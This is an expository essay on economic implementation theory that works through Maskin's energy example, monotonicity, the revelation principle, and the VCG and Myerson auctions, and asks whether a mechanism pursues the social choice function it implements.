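# Implementation theory and whether a mechanism that implements a social choice function pursues it

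## What it means to implement a social choice function

Implementation theory is a branch of economics that studies the design of rules such as auctions, voting procedures and contracts. The designer usually lacks the information needed to tell which result is best, and the people who have that information have their own interests. The theory works out which goals a rule can achieve under those conditions.

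In a sale of a single painting, three bidders would pay at most 90, 70 and 40, and each knows only her own figure. They submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder gets the painting and pays the second-highest bid. This is the one-item case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. A bidder can do no better than to bid what the painting is worth to her, because her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. If the first bidder had bid 60, she would have missed the chance to buy the painting for 70. If the second had bid 95, she would have won and paid 90 for something worth 70 to her. So all three bid their values and the painting goes to the bidder who values it most, as it would for any other three values. Economists say that the auction *implements* the efficient allocation.

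An auction can give a painting to the bidder who values it most, which is the efficient allocation, even if nobody in the room wants that allocation. The bidders want to buy the painting cheaply, the clerk who opens the envelopes applies a formula, and the seller may care only about the money. The auction rule itself might pursue efficiency, or it might be just a fixed mapping from bids to outcomes, whose goal, if there is one, belongs to whoever chose it. Which view is right depends partly on what "implements" means, and the definition includes conditions that this example doesn't show.

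### States, mechanisms and equilibria

The standard definitions, set out in *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom 2002), begin with a set A of possible outcomes, a group of n participants and a set Θ of possible states. A *state* θ is everything relevant that the participants know and the designer may not, especially their preferences. Each participant's part of the state is their *type*. At the painting sale the state is the list 90, 70, 40, and the first bidder's type is 90. The number uᵢ(a, θ) measures how much participant i likes outcome a in state θ.

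A *social choice function* f : Θ → A assigns the desired outcome to every state. A *social choice rule* F may assign several acceptable outcomes to a state. The definition of a social choice function doesn't specify whose desires it expresses. Corchón (2007), in *The Theory of Implementation*, observes that they could be those of a democratic society, a dictator or a benevolent planner. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, adds that the participants can design the mechanism themselves, as a home owner and a builder do when they draw up a contract.

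A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages Mᵢ for each participant and an *outcome function* g, which assigns one outcome g(m₁, …, mₙ) to every combination of messages. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz distinguishes a mechanism, which contains only messages and physical outcomes, from a game, which also includes the players' preferences over those outcomes. A change in preferences therefore changes the game but not the mechanism. Legislation can change the mechanism directly, but it can change the game only by changing the mechanism.

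To predict what a mechanism will yield, one needs a theory of how people behave in it. The usual choice is *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of messages m\* from which no participant gains by departing alone:

uᵢ(g(m\*), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m\*₋ᵢ), θ) for every participant i and every message mᵢ,

where m\*₋ᵢ stands for the messages of everyone except i. The definition suits cases in which the participants all know the state and only the designer is ignorant. Where each participant knows only her own type, a strategy is a plan that assigns a message to each type she might have, and *Bayesian equilibrium* is the condition that no one can raise her expected utility by changing her plan. A *dominant strategy* is more robust than either, since it is at least as good as any other whatever the rest do. Bidding one's value for the painting is a dominant strategy.

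Let E(θ) be the set of outcomes that the mechanism's equilibria produce in state θ. The mechanism *fully implements* F if E(θ) = F(θ) in every state, which means that every equilibrium outcome is acceptable and every acceptable outcome is an equilibrium outcome. It *partially implements* F if in every state at least one equilibrium yields an outcome in F(θ), whatever the others yield. Novikov (2026) places weak implementation between the two in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*: every state has an equilibrium and all equilibrium outcomes are acceptable, but some acceptable outcomes may never occur. Weak and full implementation coincide for a social choice function, because it assigns only one outcome to each state. Terminology varies, and Serrano treats "partial" and "weak" as synonyms. From here on, "implementation" without an adjective means full implementation.

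### Maskin's energy example

Eric Maskin, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics with Hurwicz and Roger Myerson for this body of work, has a small example that shows the whole apparatus in motion. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, imagines an energy authority that must pick one fuel for a society of two consumers, Alice and Bob. In state 1 the two care mostly about the present; in state 2 they give great weight to the future. Alice wants convenience and expects technical progress to make nuclear power easy to use one day. Bob wants safety, and in the long run he worries about nuclear waste. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

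| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2 | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3 | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority would like a fuel that is the first or second choice of both Alice and Bob. That gives f(state 1) = oil and f(state 2) = gas. They know which state they are in, but the authority does not.

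The authority might ask Alice and Bob which state they are in, promising oil if both say "state 1", gas if both say "state 2", and a coin toss between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, and saying "state 2" raises the chance of gas by one half whatever Bob says, so she always says it. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore tosses the coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

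Now suppose that Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob, at the same moment, chooses Left or Right, and the authority delivers the fuel in the matching cell:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is dominant for Bob. If Alice plays Top, Left gets him oil rather than coal, and if she plays Bottom, it gets him nuclear power, his favourite, rather than gas, his least favourite. Alice can work out that Bob will play Left, so she chooses between oil and nuclear power, and plays Top to get oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, because she prefers nuclear power to oil and gas to coal. Bob then chooses between nuclear power and gas, and plays Right to get gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and its outcome is the fuel that f prescribes.

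Alice pursues convenience and Bob pursues safety. Neither considers the authority's aim of a fuel both can live with, and the authority learns the state only by seeing which cell comes up. The players do, however, need to know each other's preferences. Top is not dominant for Alice in state 1, because if Bob played Right, she would rather play Bottom and have gas. She plays Top only because she can predict Bob's move from his preferences.

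The table also resembles the failed scheme. If we rename Top and Left "state 1", and Bottom and Right "state 2", it becomes a mechanism in which the authority asks both consumers for the state. The only difference is what happens when the consumers disagree. The failed scheme uses a coin toss, whereas the table selects coal or nuclear power, though in equilibrium the consumers don't disagree.

### Maskin monotonicity

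Some goals cannot be implemented by any such table, however large. Maskin found the property that separates these goals from the rest, now called *Maskin monotonicity*. Suppose that outcome a is optimal in state θ, and that when the state changes to θ′, a does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. Monotonicity requires that a also be optimal in θ′. Formally, if a ∈ F(θ), and if uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) implies uᵢ(a, θ′) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ′) for every participant i and every outcome b, then a ∈ F(θ′).

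The authority's function passes the test. Oil is optimal in state 1 and loses that status in state 2, but on the way it drops below coal and nuclear power in Alice's ranking. Gas drops below the same two fuels in Bob's ranking on the way back. Maskin then alters the example so that the test fails:

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas | nuclear | gas | nuclear |
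| 2 | oil | oil | oil | oil |
| 3 | coal | coal | nuclear | coal |
| 4 | nuclear | gas | coal | gas |
| **Prescribed fuel** | oil | oil | nuclear | nuclear |

The states differ only in that Alice has swapped the two fuels at the bottom of her list. Oil has not fallen in anyone's ranking, yet the function now prescribes nuclear power.

No mechanism implements this function in Nash equilibrium. If one did, it would have a pair of strategies, one for Alice and one for Bob, that form an equilibrium in state 1 with oil as the outcome. Bob's ranking is the same in state 2, so he still cannot gain there by changing his strategy. Alice could gain only by switching to a strategy that yields gas, the only fuel she ranks above oil in state 2. But she also ranks gas above oil in state 1, so the same switch would have benefited her there, and the pair would not have been an equilibrium in state 1. The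 pair is therefore also an equilibrium in state 2, where oil is the wrong outcome.

The argument holds for any number of players and any mechanism. At an equilibrium with outcome a, no participant can get an outcome she prefers to a by changing only her own message. If preferences change but a does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking, this is still true, so the same messages remain an equilibrium. Every rule that some mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium is therefore monotonic.

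Maskin's second theorem is a near converse. With at least three people, any rule that is monotonic and satisfies *no veto power* is implementable. No veto power means that if everyone except perhaps one person ranks an outcome first, the rule must accept it. This condition holds automatically when the outcomes are divisions of goods and each person wants the largest share, because no two people can then have the same favourite.

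Maskin and Sjostrom prove the theorem by building the mechanism. Each participant announces a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all announce the same state and the same outcome, and the rule allows that outcome in that state, they get it. If exactly one person dissents, she gets the outcome she named if she would not prefer it to the others' outcome in the state they announced. Otherwise, the others' outcome stands. If the disagreement is wider, the numbers determine which participant gets the outcome he named.

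Truth-telling is an equilibrium because a lone dissenter cannot gain. A unanimous lie can also be an equilibrium, but only if every outcome that a participant truly prefers to the announced one is an outcome she would also prefer to it in the false state. The announced outcome then falls in nobody's ranking between the false state and the true one, so monotonicity makes it acceptable in the true state too. In an equilibrium with some disagreement, all participants but at most one could choose the outcome by changing their number. They must therefore already have their favourite, and the no-veto-power condition makes that outcome acceptable.

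Three participants are easier to handle than two because a lone dissenter stands out against a majority. When two participants contradict each other, it may be impossible to tell which one has departed from the equilibrium. The energy example works with two participants only because it has so few states.

Monotonicity is a severe condition for functions, as opposed to rules that may allow several outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom report that if participants may hold any strict ranking and a function selects at least three different outcomes across the states, it can be monotonic only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always follows the ranking of one fixed person. Useful results come from narrowing the set of states, as in the energy example, or from using rules that allow several outcomes.

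### The revelation principle and its limit

Much of applied mechanism design proceeds without any of this because of the *revelation principle*, which several researchers found independently in the 1970s. A *direct mechanism* is one in which each participant reports a type, and it is *incentive compatible* if reporting truthfully is an equilibrium. According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some incentive-compatible direct mechanism produces the same outcome. A designer looking for the best attainable result can therefore consider only direct mechanisms in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

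The proof in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) starts from an equilibrium of some mechanism in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). It then constructs a new mechanism in which participants report types, and a report of t′ has the same effect as the message m(t′) had in the old one. If a participant of type t could gain by reporting t′, they could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending m(t′) instead of m(t), so the original messages would not have been an equilibrium. Corchón compares the new mechanism to a mediator who plays your best strategy for you once you say who you are, so you gain nothing by lying.

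The principle guarantees one good equilibrium. Corchón complains that economists misread it as permission to consider only incentive compatibility, when truth-telling may be just one of many equilibria. Maskin's second energy table can illustrate this problem, although he does not use it for this purpose. Suppose the authority asks both consumers for the state and delivers oil if both say "state 1", nuclear power if both say "state 2", and coal if they disagree. Honest reports are an equilibrium in both states because neither consumer ever prefers coal to the fuel that honesty brings, so the mechanism partially implements the function. But in state 2 both consumers also prefer oil to coal, so it is also an equilibrium for both to report "state 1". Alice prefers this equilibrium because she likes oil better than nuclear power.

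When three or more participants all know the state, any social choice function can be partially implemented. *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey 1995) describes an "agreement mechanism" in which each person reports everyone's preferences, and the designer acts on the report if all, or all but one, agree. Honest reporting is an equilibrium because no single dissenter can change the outcome. For the same reason, every unanimous report, even a false one, is an equilibrium in every state. We therefore learn nothing about a function from the fact that it can be partially implemented in this setting.

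The problem also arises in the double auction, a trading rule that economists take seriously. A seller and a buyer each name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. According to the Academy's survey, when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one equilibrium leads to trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, and no mechanism with voluntary participation yields larger expected gains from trade. The auction also has infinitely many other equilibria, and the worst of them yield no gains.

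### From institutions to goals

Implementation theory grew out of the political debate over central planning in the 1930s. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planner could match free markets and correct their failures, while Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied that planning could come close. According to Maskin, Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because the two sides had not defined words such as "decentralization" and lacked the mathematics to settle the dispute. In papers of 1960 and 1972, he defined a mechanism as a system for exchanging messages, with a rule fixed in advance that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The market is one of a vast number of mechanisms in this sense. The 1972 paper also introduced incentive compatibility.

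Hurwicz also reversed the usual inquiry, in which economists took an institution as given and asked what it would lead to. According to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, he started with the properties he wanted in the results and asked whether any mechanism would produce them. *The design of resource allocation mechanisms* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) opens by explaining that its title uses the word "design" because the structure of the economic system is the unknown in the problem. Corchón writes the problem as an equation, E(θ) = F(θ) for all θ, which the designer solves for the mechanism.

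A Soviet school developed similar mathematics from the planners' perspective. According to Novikov, Vladimir Burkov and colleagues at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow studied, from 1969, organisations in which a governing body sets plans based on its subordinates' reports. They scored a scheme by the governing body's own objective, at either the best or the worst solution of the subordinates' game. Novikov matches scoring at the best solution to partial implementation, and scoring at the worst to the requirement that all equilibria be acceptable.

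In both traditions, somebody has the goal first, and the mechanism is then introduced as a way to achieve it. This is one reason to doubt that the goal is the mechanism's own.

### A relation among four things

In Palfrey's definition, a mechanism implements F *via* an equilibrium concept *in* a domain, which consists of the participants and the preferences they might have. Implementation is thus a relation among a rule, a population, a set of states and an equilibrium concept. It can fail when the population, the states or the equilibrium concept changes, even if the rule stays the same.

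Whether a mechanism implements a social choice function depends on the equilibrium concept. The painting auction implements the efficient allocation in dominant strategies but not in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the bidder who values the painting at 40 bids 200 and the other two bid nothing. She wins and pays nothing, and neither rival can gain by outbidding her, since that would mean paying 200. These bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium, yet the painting goes to the person who values it least. Maskin and Sjostrom also describe refinements of Nash equilibrium that exclude some implausible equilibria and make many non-monotonic rules implementable. They point out that the designer cannot choose the concept, because it depends on how people actually behave.

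A mechanism can also stop implementing a social choice function when the population changes. Suppose the authority's table of four fuels stays the same, but Bob chooses the row and Alice the column. In state 1, Bob would move from oil to nuclear power, Alice from nuclear power to gas, Bob from gas to coal, and Alice from coal back to oil, so no cell is an equilibrium. A similar cycle runs the other way in state 2. Unless the players randomise, the table no longer implements any social choice function.

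The same cycles appear if Alice and Bob keep their seats but each chooses what is best for the other. A table that leads them to a fuel both can accept when they are selfish may therefore have no stable result when they are altruists. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, study this behavior using Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents together do the best they can for her. They prove that every rule implementable among such altruists is also implementable among self-interested people, and that the converse is false. When people may hold any strict ranking, the only efficient rules implementable among altruists are dictatorial.

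Hurwicz argued that implementation also requires enforcement, because an equilibrium is stable only against moves that the rules permit, and a player may do better by making an illegal one. "Genuine implementation", as he called it, also takes the money, information and legal authority to run the institution.

### Three meanings of "pursue"

Pursuing an outcome may mean only bringing it about reliably over a range of conditions. The authority's table does this in both states, provided that the right people fill the right roles and play the equilibrium. This standard is easy to meet. A rule that delivers coal whatever anyone says meets it, for example. More generally, every mechanism with an equilibrium in each state implements its own "performance correspondence", which is Postlewaite and Schmeidler's term for the list of a mechanism's equilibrium outcomes in each state.

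"Implement" may also mean that someone built the mechanism to produce the outcome. Whether someone did is a matter of the mechanism's history, and a mechanism can have this history without being reliable, or the reverse. The authority devised the coin-toss scheme to get a fuel both consumers could accept, but the scheme fails half the time. A clerk who filled in four cells at random might produce Maskin's table, which would deliver the right fuel in both states even though no one built it to do so.

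In the most demanding sense, to pursue an outcome is to choose an action because it leads to that outcome, and to choose a different action if that one would lead there instead. An authority that knew the state would act in this way. It would order oil in state 1 because both consumers could live with oil, and would change the order to gas on learning that the state had changed. Alice and Bob also act for the sake of something, but Alice acts for convenience and Bob for safety. The table assigns coal to Top and Right in both states, even though neither Alice nor Bob ever ranks coal higher than third.

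## Two auctions and the objectives they are designed for

The authority's table of fuels has four cells, and anyone can check it by hand. An auction has to work for every list of values that bidders might hold, so its designers choose a quantity to maximize and derive the rule from it. The quantity is usually either the total value that the participants get from the outcome, which is largest when the allocation is efficient, or the seller's revenue. The standard auction for total value is VCG, and the standard auction for revenue is the one Roger Myerson derived in 1981. If the seller has one item and cannot tell the bidders apart in advance, the two rules usually differ only in a *reserve price*, below which the seller keeps the item.

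### From the second price to VCG

Abba Lerner had suggested that a state agency could correct markets with too few traders by "counterspeculation", but had not explained how. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey tried to work out the details in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. To set the right price, the agency must learn supply and demand from the traders, who gain by understating both. Vickrey proposed paying a seller, for each successive unit, the price that would have prevailed if she had stopped at that unit. Sellers then have no direct reason to misreport. Buyers face a matching schedule, and the agency pays out more than it takes in, so Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify the full scheme.

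A single indivisible item is cheaper to sell. In an ordinary ascending auction, the bidding stops at about the second-highest value, and the bidder with the highest value wins. Vickrey looked for a sealed-bid procedure with the same result and arrived at the second-price rule of the painting sale. He wanted an efficient allocation, and he also liked that each bidder need only work out what the item is worth to her. If winners paid their own bids, she would also have to guess what the others would bid. Ausubel and Milgrom write in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that economists largely ignored the discovery for a decade.

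Edward Clarke (1971), writing about public goods, and Theodore Groves (1973) carried the idea beyond auctions. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states Clarke's rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a bridge: anyone whose report changes the decision pays the net value that everybody else placed on the opposite course. Groves, in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head allocates resources based on reports from division managers. Each manager keeps his own division's profit, and the head adds the profit he expects the other divisions to make, given the reports, minus a constant. A manager's income then rises and falls with the profit of the whole conglomerate, so he has no reason to mislead the head. In Groves's model, the conglomerate's objective comes from the head's preferences.

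The general mechanism, as the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden (2013) presents it in his lecture notes, applies to any finite set of possible decisions. Participant i attaches a value vᵢ(a), in money, to each decision a, and cares about that value less whatever she pays. She reports values bᵢ(a), which may or may not be true. Write B₋ᵢ(a) for the total value that everyone except i reports for a. The allocation rule selects the decision a\* that maximises total reported value,

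b₁(a) + b₂(a) + … + bₙ(a),

and the payment rule charges participant i

pᵢ = maxₐ B₋ᵢ(a) − B₋ᵢ(a\*).

The first term is the most the others could have had, by their own reports, if i had stayed away. The second is what they have when she takes part. She therefore pays for the loss her presence causes them. At the painting sale, the first bidder kept the painting from someone who valued it at 70, so she paid 70.

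To see why truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, subtract the payment from i's value for the chosen decision. Her net gain is

vᵢ(a\*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(a\*) + B₋ᵢ(a\*)] − maxₐ B₋ᵢ(a).

Her report cannot change the last term, which depends only on the others' reports. It can affect the bracket only through the choice of a\*. If she could choose the decision herself, she would maximise vᵢ(a) + B₋ᵢ(a). The allocation rule maximises bᵢ(a) + B₋ᵢ(a). When she reports truthfully, the two expressions are equal, so the rule selects the decision she would have chosen. No other report can give her a higher payoff, whatever the others report.

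The formula also shows that an honest participant gains the amount by which her participation raises total value. If no decision has a negative value for her, she never loses by taking part. When everyone reports truthfully, total reported value equals total value, so the decision is efficient in every state.

### Two items and three bidders

Suppose a seller offers two items, A and B. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 and has no use for either item alone. Bidder 2 wants only A and values it at 6, while bidder 3 wants only B and values it at 7. All three report truthfully. To find the allocation and the payments, we need the highest total with everyone present and the highest total without each bidder in turn:

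| Bidders counted | Best allocation | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| All three | A to bidder 2, B to bidder 3 | 13 |
| All but bidder 1 | A to bidder 2, B to bidder 3 | 13 |
| All but bidder 2 | A and B to bidder 1 | 10 |
| All but bidder 3 | A and B to bidder 1 | 10 |

Bidders 2 and 3 win. The others could have had a total value of 10 without bidder 2 but have only bidder 3's 7 with her, so she pays 10 − 7 = 3. By the same reasoning, bidder 3 pays 10 − 6 = 4. Bidder 1 gets nothing and pays nothing. Each winner gains 3, which is the amount her presence adds to the total value.

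Bidder 2 cannot improve on this. Any report above 3 wins her the item at the same price of 3. If she reported 2, the two small bids would add up to 9, so bidder 1 would win both items and bidder 2 would gain nothing.

The allocation is efficient, but the seller collects only 7, even though bidder 1 would have paid up to 10. As long as the two winners' values add up to more than 10 and neither exceeds 10, revenue is (10 − v₃) + (10 − v₂), or 20 minus the sum of their values, so each extra unit of value to the winners reduces revenue by one unit. If bidders 2 and 3 valued their items at 10 each, the total value would be 20 and the revenue would be zero.

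Roughgarden gives a similar example in which adding a third bidder cuts revenue from 1 to 0, and he calls such outcomes a dealbreaker in practice. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) also lists low revenue among its objections, along with conspiracies among bidders. None of this counts against VCG as a way to achieve efficiency, since the payments are designed to make honesty worthwhile and the seller's revenue is a by-product.

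### Why revenue needs probabilities

The difference between the two objectives appears even with one item and one bidder. The only truthful auctions in that case are take-it-or-leave-it prices and random mixtures of them. A seller who cares about total value, and has no use for the item herself, should set the price at zero so that the bidder always gets it. Roughgarden (2016) observes in *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* that she will never regret that price, even after learning what the bidder would have paid.

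A seller who cares about revenue will almost always have regrets. A price of 20 is excellent if the bidder's value is 21, poor if it is 60, and useless if it is 19. No price is best for all three, so the seller needs some way to trade one case off against another. The usual way is to assume that she has a probability distribution for the bidder's value. Let F(r) be the probability that the value is below r. A price of r then brings in r with probability 1 − F(r), and she chooses r to maximise

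r(1 − F(r)).

If the bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the expected revenue from a price r is r(1 − r). The best price is 1/2, and the expected revenue is then 1/4. Half the time the seller sells nothing, although the bidder is willing to pay something and she has no use for the item herself.

### Virtual value

With several bidders, the seller has far more options, including ascending or descending prices, entry fees, lotteries and rules nobody has tried. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, found the best option for a seller with one item, assuming that the bidders' values are independent and that the seller knows the distribution of each. She can limit the search to direct mechanisms in which honest reports are an equilibrium, by the revelation principle. The argument is shortest for auctions without lotteries in which honesty is a dominant strategy and losers pay nothing.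 Roughgarden notes that the seller loses no revenue by requiring dominant strategies.

When the other bids are fixed, the price bidder i pays if she wins cannot depend on her own bid, because otherwise she would submit whichever winning bid had the lowest price. She must also win when her value is above that price and lose when it is below. In every such auction, she therefore faces a threshold z set by the other bids. She wins if she bids more than z, and she then pays z. Her expected payment is z(1 − F(z)), as if the seller had posted a price of z.

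Now let f be the density of her value, which measures how likely values near a given point are, and define her *virtual value* as

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v).

Average this quantity over the cases in which she wins, which are the values above z. Multiplying φ(v) by the density gives v·f(v) − (1 − F(v)), and this is the derivative of −v(1 − F(v)). The integral from z up to the highest possible value is therefore z(1 − F(z)), because 1 − F is zero at the top. That is exactly her expected payment. Adding up over the bidders and averaging over all their values, we get

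expected revenue = expected virtual value of the winner,

where the virtual value counts as zero if nobody wins. Roughgarden proves the same equation for a wider class of auctions, including lotteries, by changing the order of integration and integrating by parts.

Suppose a seller with one bidder lowers her price slightly from v. She gains a sale if the bidder's value is just under v, but she gives a discount if the value is higher, since that bidder would have bought anyway. The correction (1 − F(v))/f(v) is the expected discount per expected additional sale, and the virtual value is the price v minus this correction. The virtual value is negative when selling to low-value bidders costs more in discounts than it earns.

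Payments no longer appear in the problem, so the seller only has to decide who wins. For each list of values, she does best by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeping it if every virtual value is negative. (If the item is worth t₀ to her, she keeps it unless some virtual value exceeds t₀.) The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

This only works if a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser, since otherwise there is no threshold. Myerson calls the problem *regular* if φ(v) rises strictly with v for every bidder, which guarantees that condition. Uniform, exponential and lognormal distributions are regular, but many distributions with two peaks are not. Regularity fails, for example, if a bidder's value has a four in five chance of lying below 1/2, otherwise lies above it, and is uniform within each half. A value of 0.49 has a virtual value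 of about 0.36, while a value of 0.51 has a virtual value of 0.02. A rule that always chose the highest virtual value would favour the lower of the two values, so a bidder with the higher value would gain by understating it. For such cases Myerson replaces φ with a flattened version that gives the same priority to all values in the troublesome range.

If the distribution is regular and the same for every bidder, the bidder with the highest virtual value also has the highest value. The optimal auction is then an ordinary second-price auction with a reserve price equal to the v at which φ(v) equals the seller's own value for the item.

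### Two bidders with uniform values

When each of two bidders has a value uniform between 0 and 1, F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. It is zero at 1/2, which is therefore the reserve price if the seller has no use for the item. The winner pays the second bid or 1/2, whichever is higher. The effect on revenue depends on how many bidders are above the reserve:

| Bidders above 1/2 | Probability | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, reserve 1/2 |
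|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Overall** | | **1/3** | **5/12** |

The reserve makes no difference when both bids exceed it. When only one does, the reserve doubles the average price. When neither does, the seller makes no sale and loses the 1/6 that she would have collected on average. Overall, the reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, and Myerson's theorem shows that no auction can have higher expected revenue here.

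The virtual values give the same figures. Without a reserve, the average of 2v − 1 is 1/3, where v is the higher of the two values. With the reserve, the item goes unsold when 2v − 1 is negative, so those cases count as zero and the average rises to 5/12.

The reserve price lowers the expected total value of the allocation from 2/3 to 7/12, because the item goes unsold in a quarter of all cases. It also lowers the bidders' expected joint gain, which is total value less revenue, from 1/3 to 1/6. With n bidders of this kind, the chance of no sale is (1/2)ⁿ, so the reserve matters less as the number of bidders grows.

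Adding a third bidder would raise the seller's expected revenue more than the reserve does. With three such bidders and no reserve, a second-price auction has an expected revenue of 1/2. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved the general result, which Roughgarden's 2016 notes describe. If all values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder earns at least as much in expectation as the optimal auction without that bidder. An auction designed for efficiency can therefore earn more than one designed for revenue if it has more bidders.

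### Objectives and social choice functions

Saying that VCG implements efficiency and that Myerson's auction implements maximum revenue treats each objective as a social choice function, which names an outcome for each state. Efficiency supplies one, apart from ties. For example, the values 90, 70 and 40 determine the efficient allocation, regardless of how likely those values were or what happens at other values.

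A revenue goal could also take this form. The function would give the painting to the bidder with the highest value and charge her that full value, so the first bidder would get it for 90. But no mechanism implements this function if the bidders' values are independent and each bidder knows only her own. If one did, then by the revelation principle honest reporting would be an equilibrium when winners pay what they report. It isn't, because an honest bidder gains nothing from winning and could do better by slightly understating her value.

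What Myerson's seller maximises is of a different type. A lecture from the University of Edinburgh (2026) writes it as

R(M) = E[p₁(v) + … + pₙ(v)],

where M is a mechanism, v is the list of values and E is the average over all such lists. R assigns a single number to the whole mechanism. It is 1/3 for the second-price auction with two uniform bidders and 5/12 for the same auction with a reserve of 1/2. The seller compares these numbers and takes the mechanism with the highest.

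That mechanism implements a social choice function under which the higher bidder buys the item at the second value or 1/2, whichever is higher, and there is no sale if both values are below 1/2. But this function is the result of the maximisation, and in many states its outcome doesn't bring in the most money. If the values are 0.4 and 0.3, the seller keeps the item, although without the reserve she would have sold it for 0.3. She refuses to sell only because of what the reserve does in other states, such as 0.9 and 0.1, where it raises the price from 0.1 to 0.5. Once she is in the state 0.4 and 0.3, she might wish to offer the item again.

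The function also changes with the probabilities, even if the bidders' preferences stay the same. Suppose two bidders value the item at 0.9 and 0.6. If the seller believes that values are uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal auction sells the item for 0.6. If she believes they are uniform between 0 and 2, the virtual value is 2v − 2, the reserve is 1, and the item goes unsold. The efficient allocation gives the item to the bidder who values it at 0.9 in both cases.

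The objective also doesn't determine what the winner pays in each state. By Myerson's *revenue equivalence theorem*, expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each state and how much each bidder gains at her lowest possible value. With the same two uniform bidders and the same reserve, an auction in which winners pay their own bids also earns 5/12 in equilibrium. A bidder with a value of 0.9 then bids about 0.59 and pays that whenever she wins. Under the second-price rule, she would pay 0.5 if her rival's value were 0.1 and 0.8 if it were 0.8. The two auctions therefore implement different social choice functions, at least if outcomes include payments, but they serve the seller's objective equally well.

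Efficiency can be averaged over states just as revenue can, so averaging does not distinguish the two objectives. The Edinburgh lecture defines welfare as an expectation, and a designer who ranked mechanisms by expected total value would put VCG first whatever the distribution, because it achieves the highest total in every state. Roughgarden stresses how unusual this is. For most other objectives, a designer who relies on the bidders' reports cannot do as well in every state as one who knew their values.

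Once the distribution is fixed, Myerson's auction maximises the winner's virtual value in each state, but this is not the money the seller receives in that state. With values of 0.9 and 0.6, the winner's virtual value is 0.8 and the price is 0.6. The two are equal only on average, and only if the assumed distribution is correct.

### Where each objective enters the rules

In VCG the objective is part of the outcome function. Each time the auction runs, the auctioneer has to use the new bids to find the allocation with the highest total reported value. To calculate the payments, the auctioneer then has to find the highest total again, leaving out each winner in turn.

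For one painting, the search means finding the highest bid. With several items, it can be enormous. If the seller may keep items, three bidders allow 16 allocations of two items and more than a million allocations of ten. Each bidder may also have a separate value for every bundle, which is over a thousand values per bidder for ten items and over a million for twenty. Rothkopf points out that finding the winners is *NP-complete*, meaning it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

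This calculation adds up the values that bidders report. If bidder 1 in the two-item example had reported a value of 14 for the pair, she would have won both items at a price of 13. The allocation would have maximized total reported value, but its true value would have been 10 instead of 13. She would have lost 3, and VCG's efficiency depends on bidders avoiding such losses.

Myerson's auction with identical bidders can be run without calculating expected revenue. Before the first bid arrives, the designer derives the virtual value from a distribution representing the seller's beliefs about bidders' values, then sets the reserve price at the point where the virtual value is zero. A clerk who is given that reserve, say 1/2, can then run the auction without knowing what a virtual value is or that the auction was designed to maximize revenue, and a designer with a different aim might have chosen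 the same reserve.

Myerson notes that the densities do not appear in his payment formula, so honest reporting remains optimal for the bidders even if the seller has misjudged the distribution of their values. Suppose she sets a reserve of 1/2, but the values of her two bidders are actually uniform between 0 and 2. Both still bid truthfully, and she earns 0.75 on average, compared with 0.83 if she had set a reserve of 1. The bids in a single sale won't reveal the mistake unless one of them is above 1, and even then the rule does not use that information.

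A single number is enough only if the bidders have the same distribution. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and bidder 2's between 0 and 60. Their virtual values are 2v − 100 and 2v − 60, so their reserves are 50 and 30. If bidder 1 bids 70 and bidder 2 bids 55, the virtual values are 40 and 50, and bidder 2 wins although she values the item less. She pays 50, the bid at which her virtual value would equal bidder 1's. The handicap against bidder 1 discourages that bidder from understating a high value. For distributions of other shapes, the rules must include a separate function for each bidder to convert bids into priorities, but the seller can still work these out in advance.

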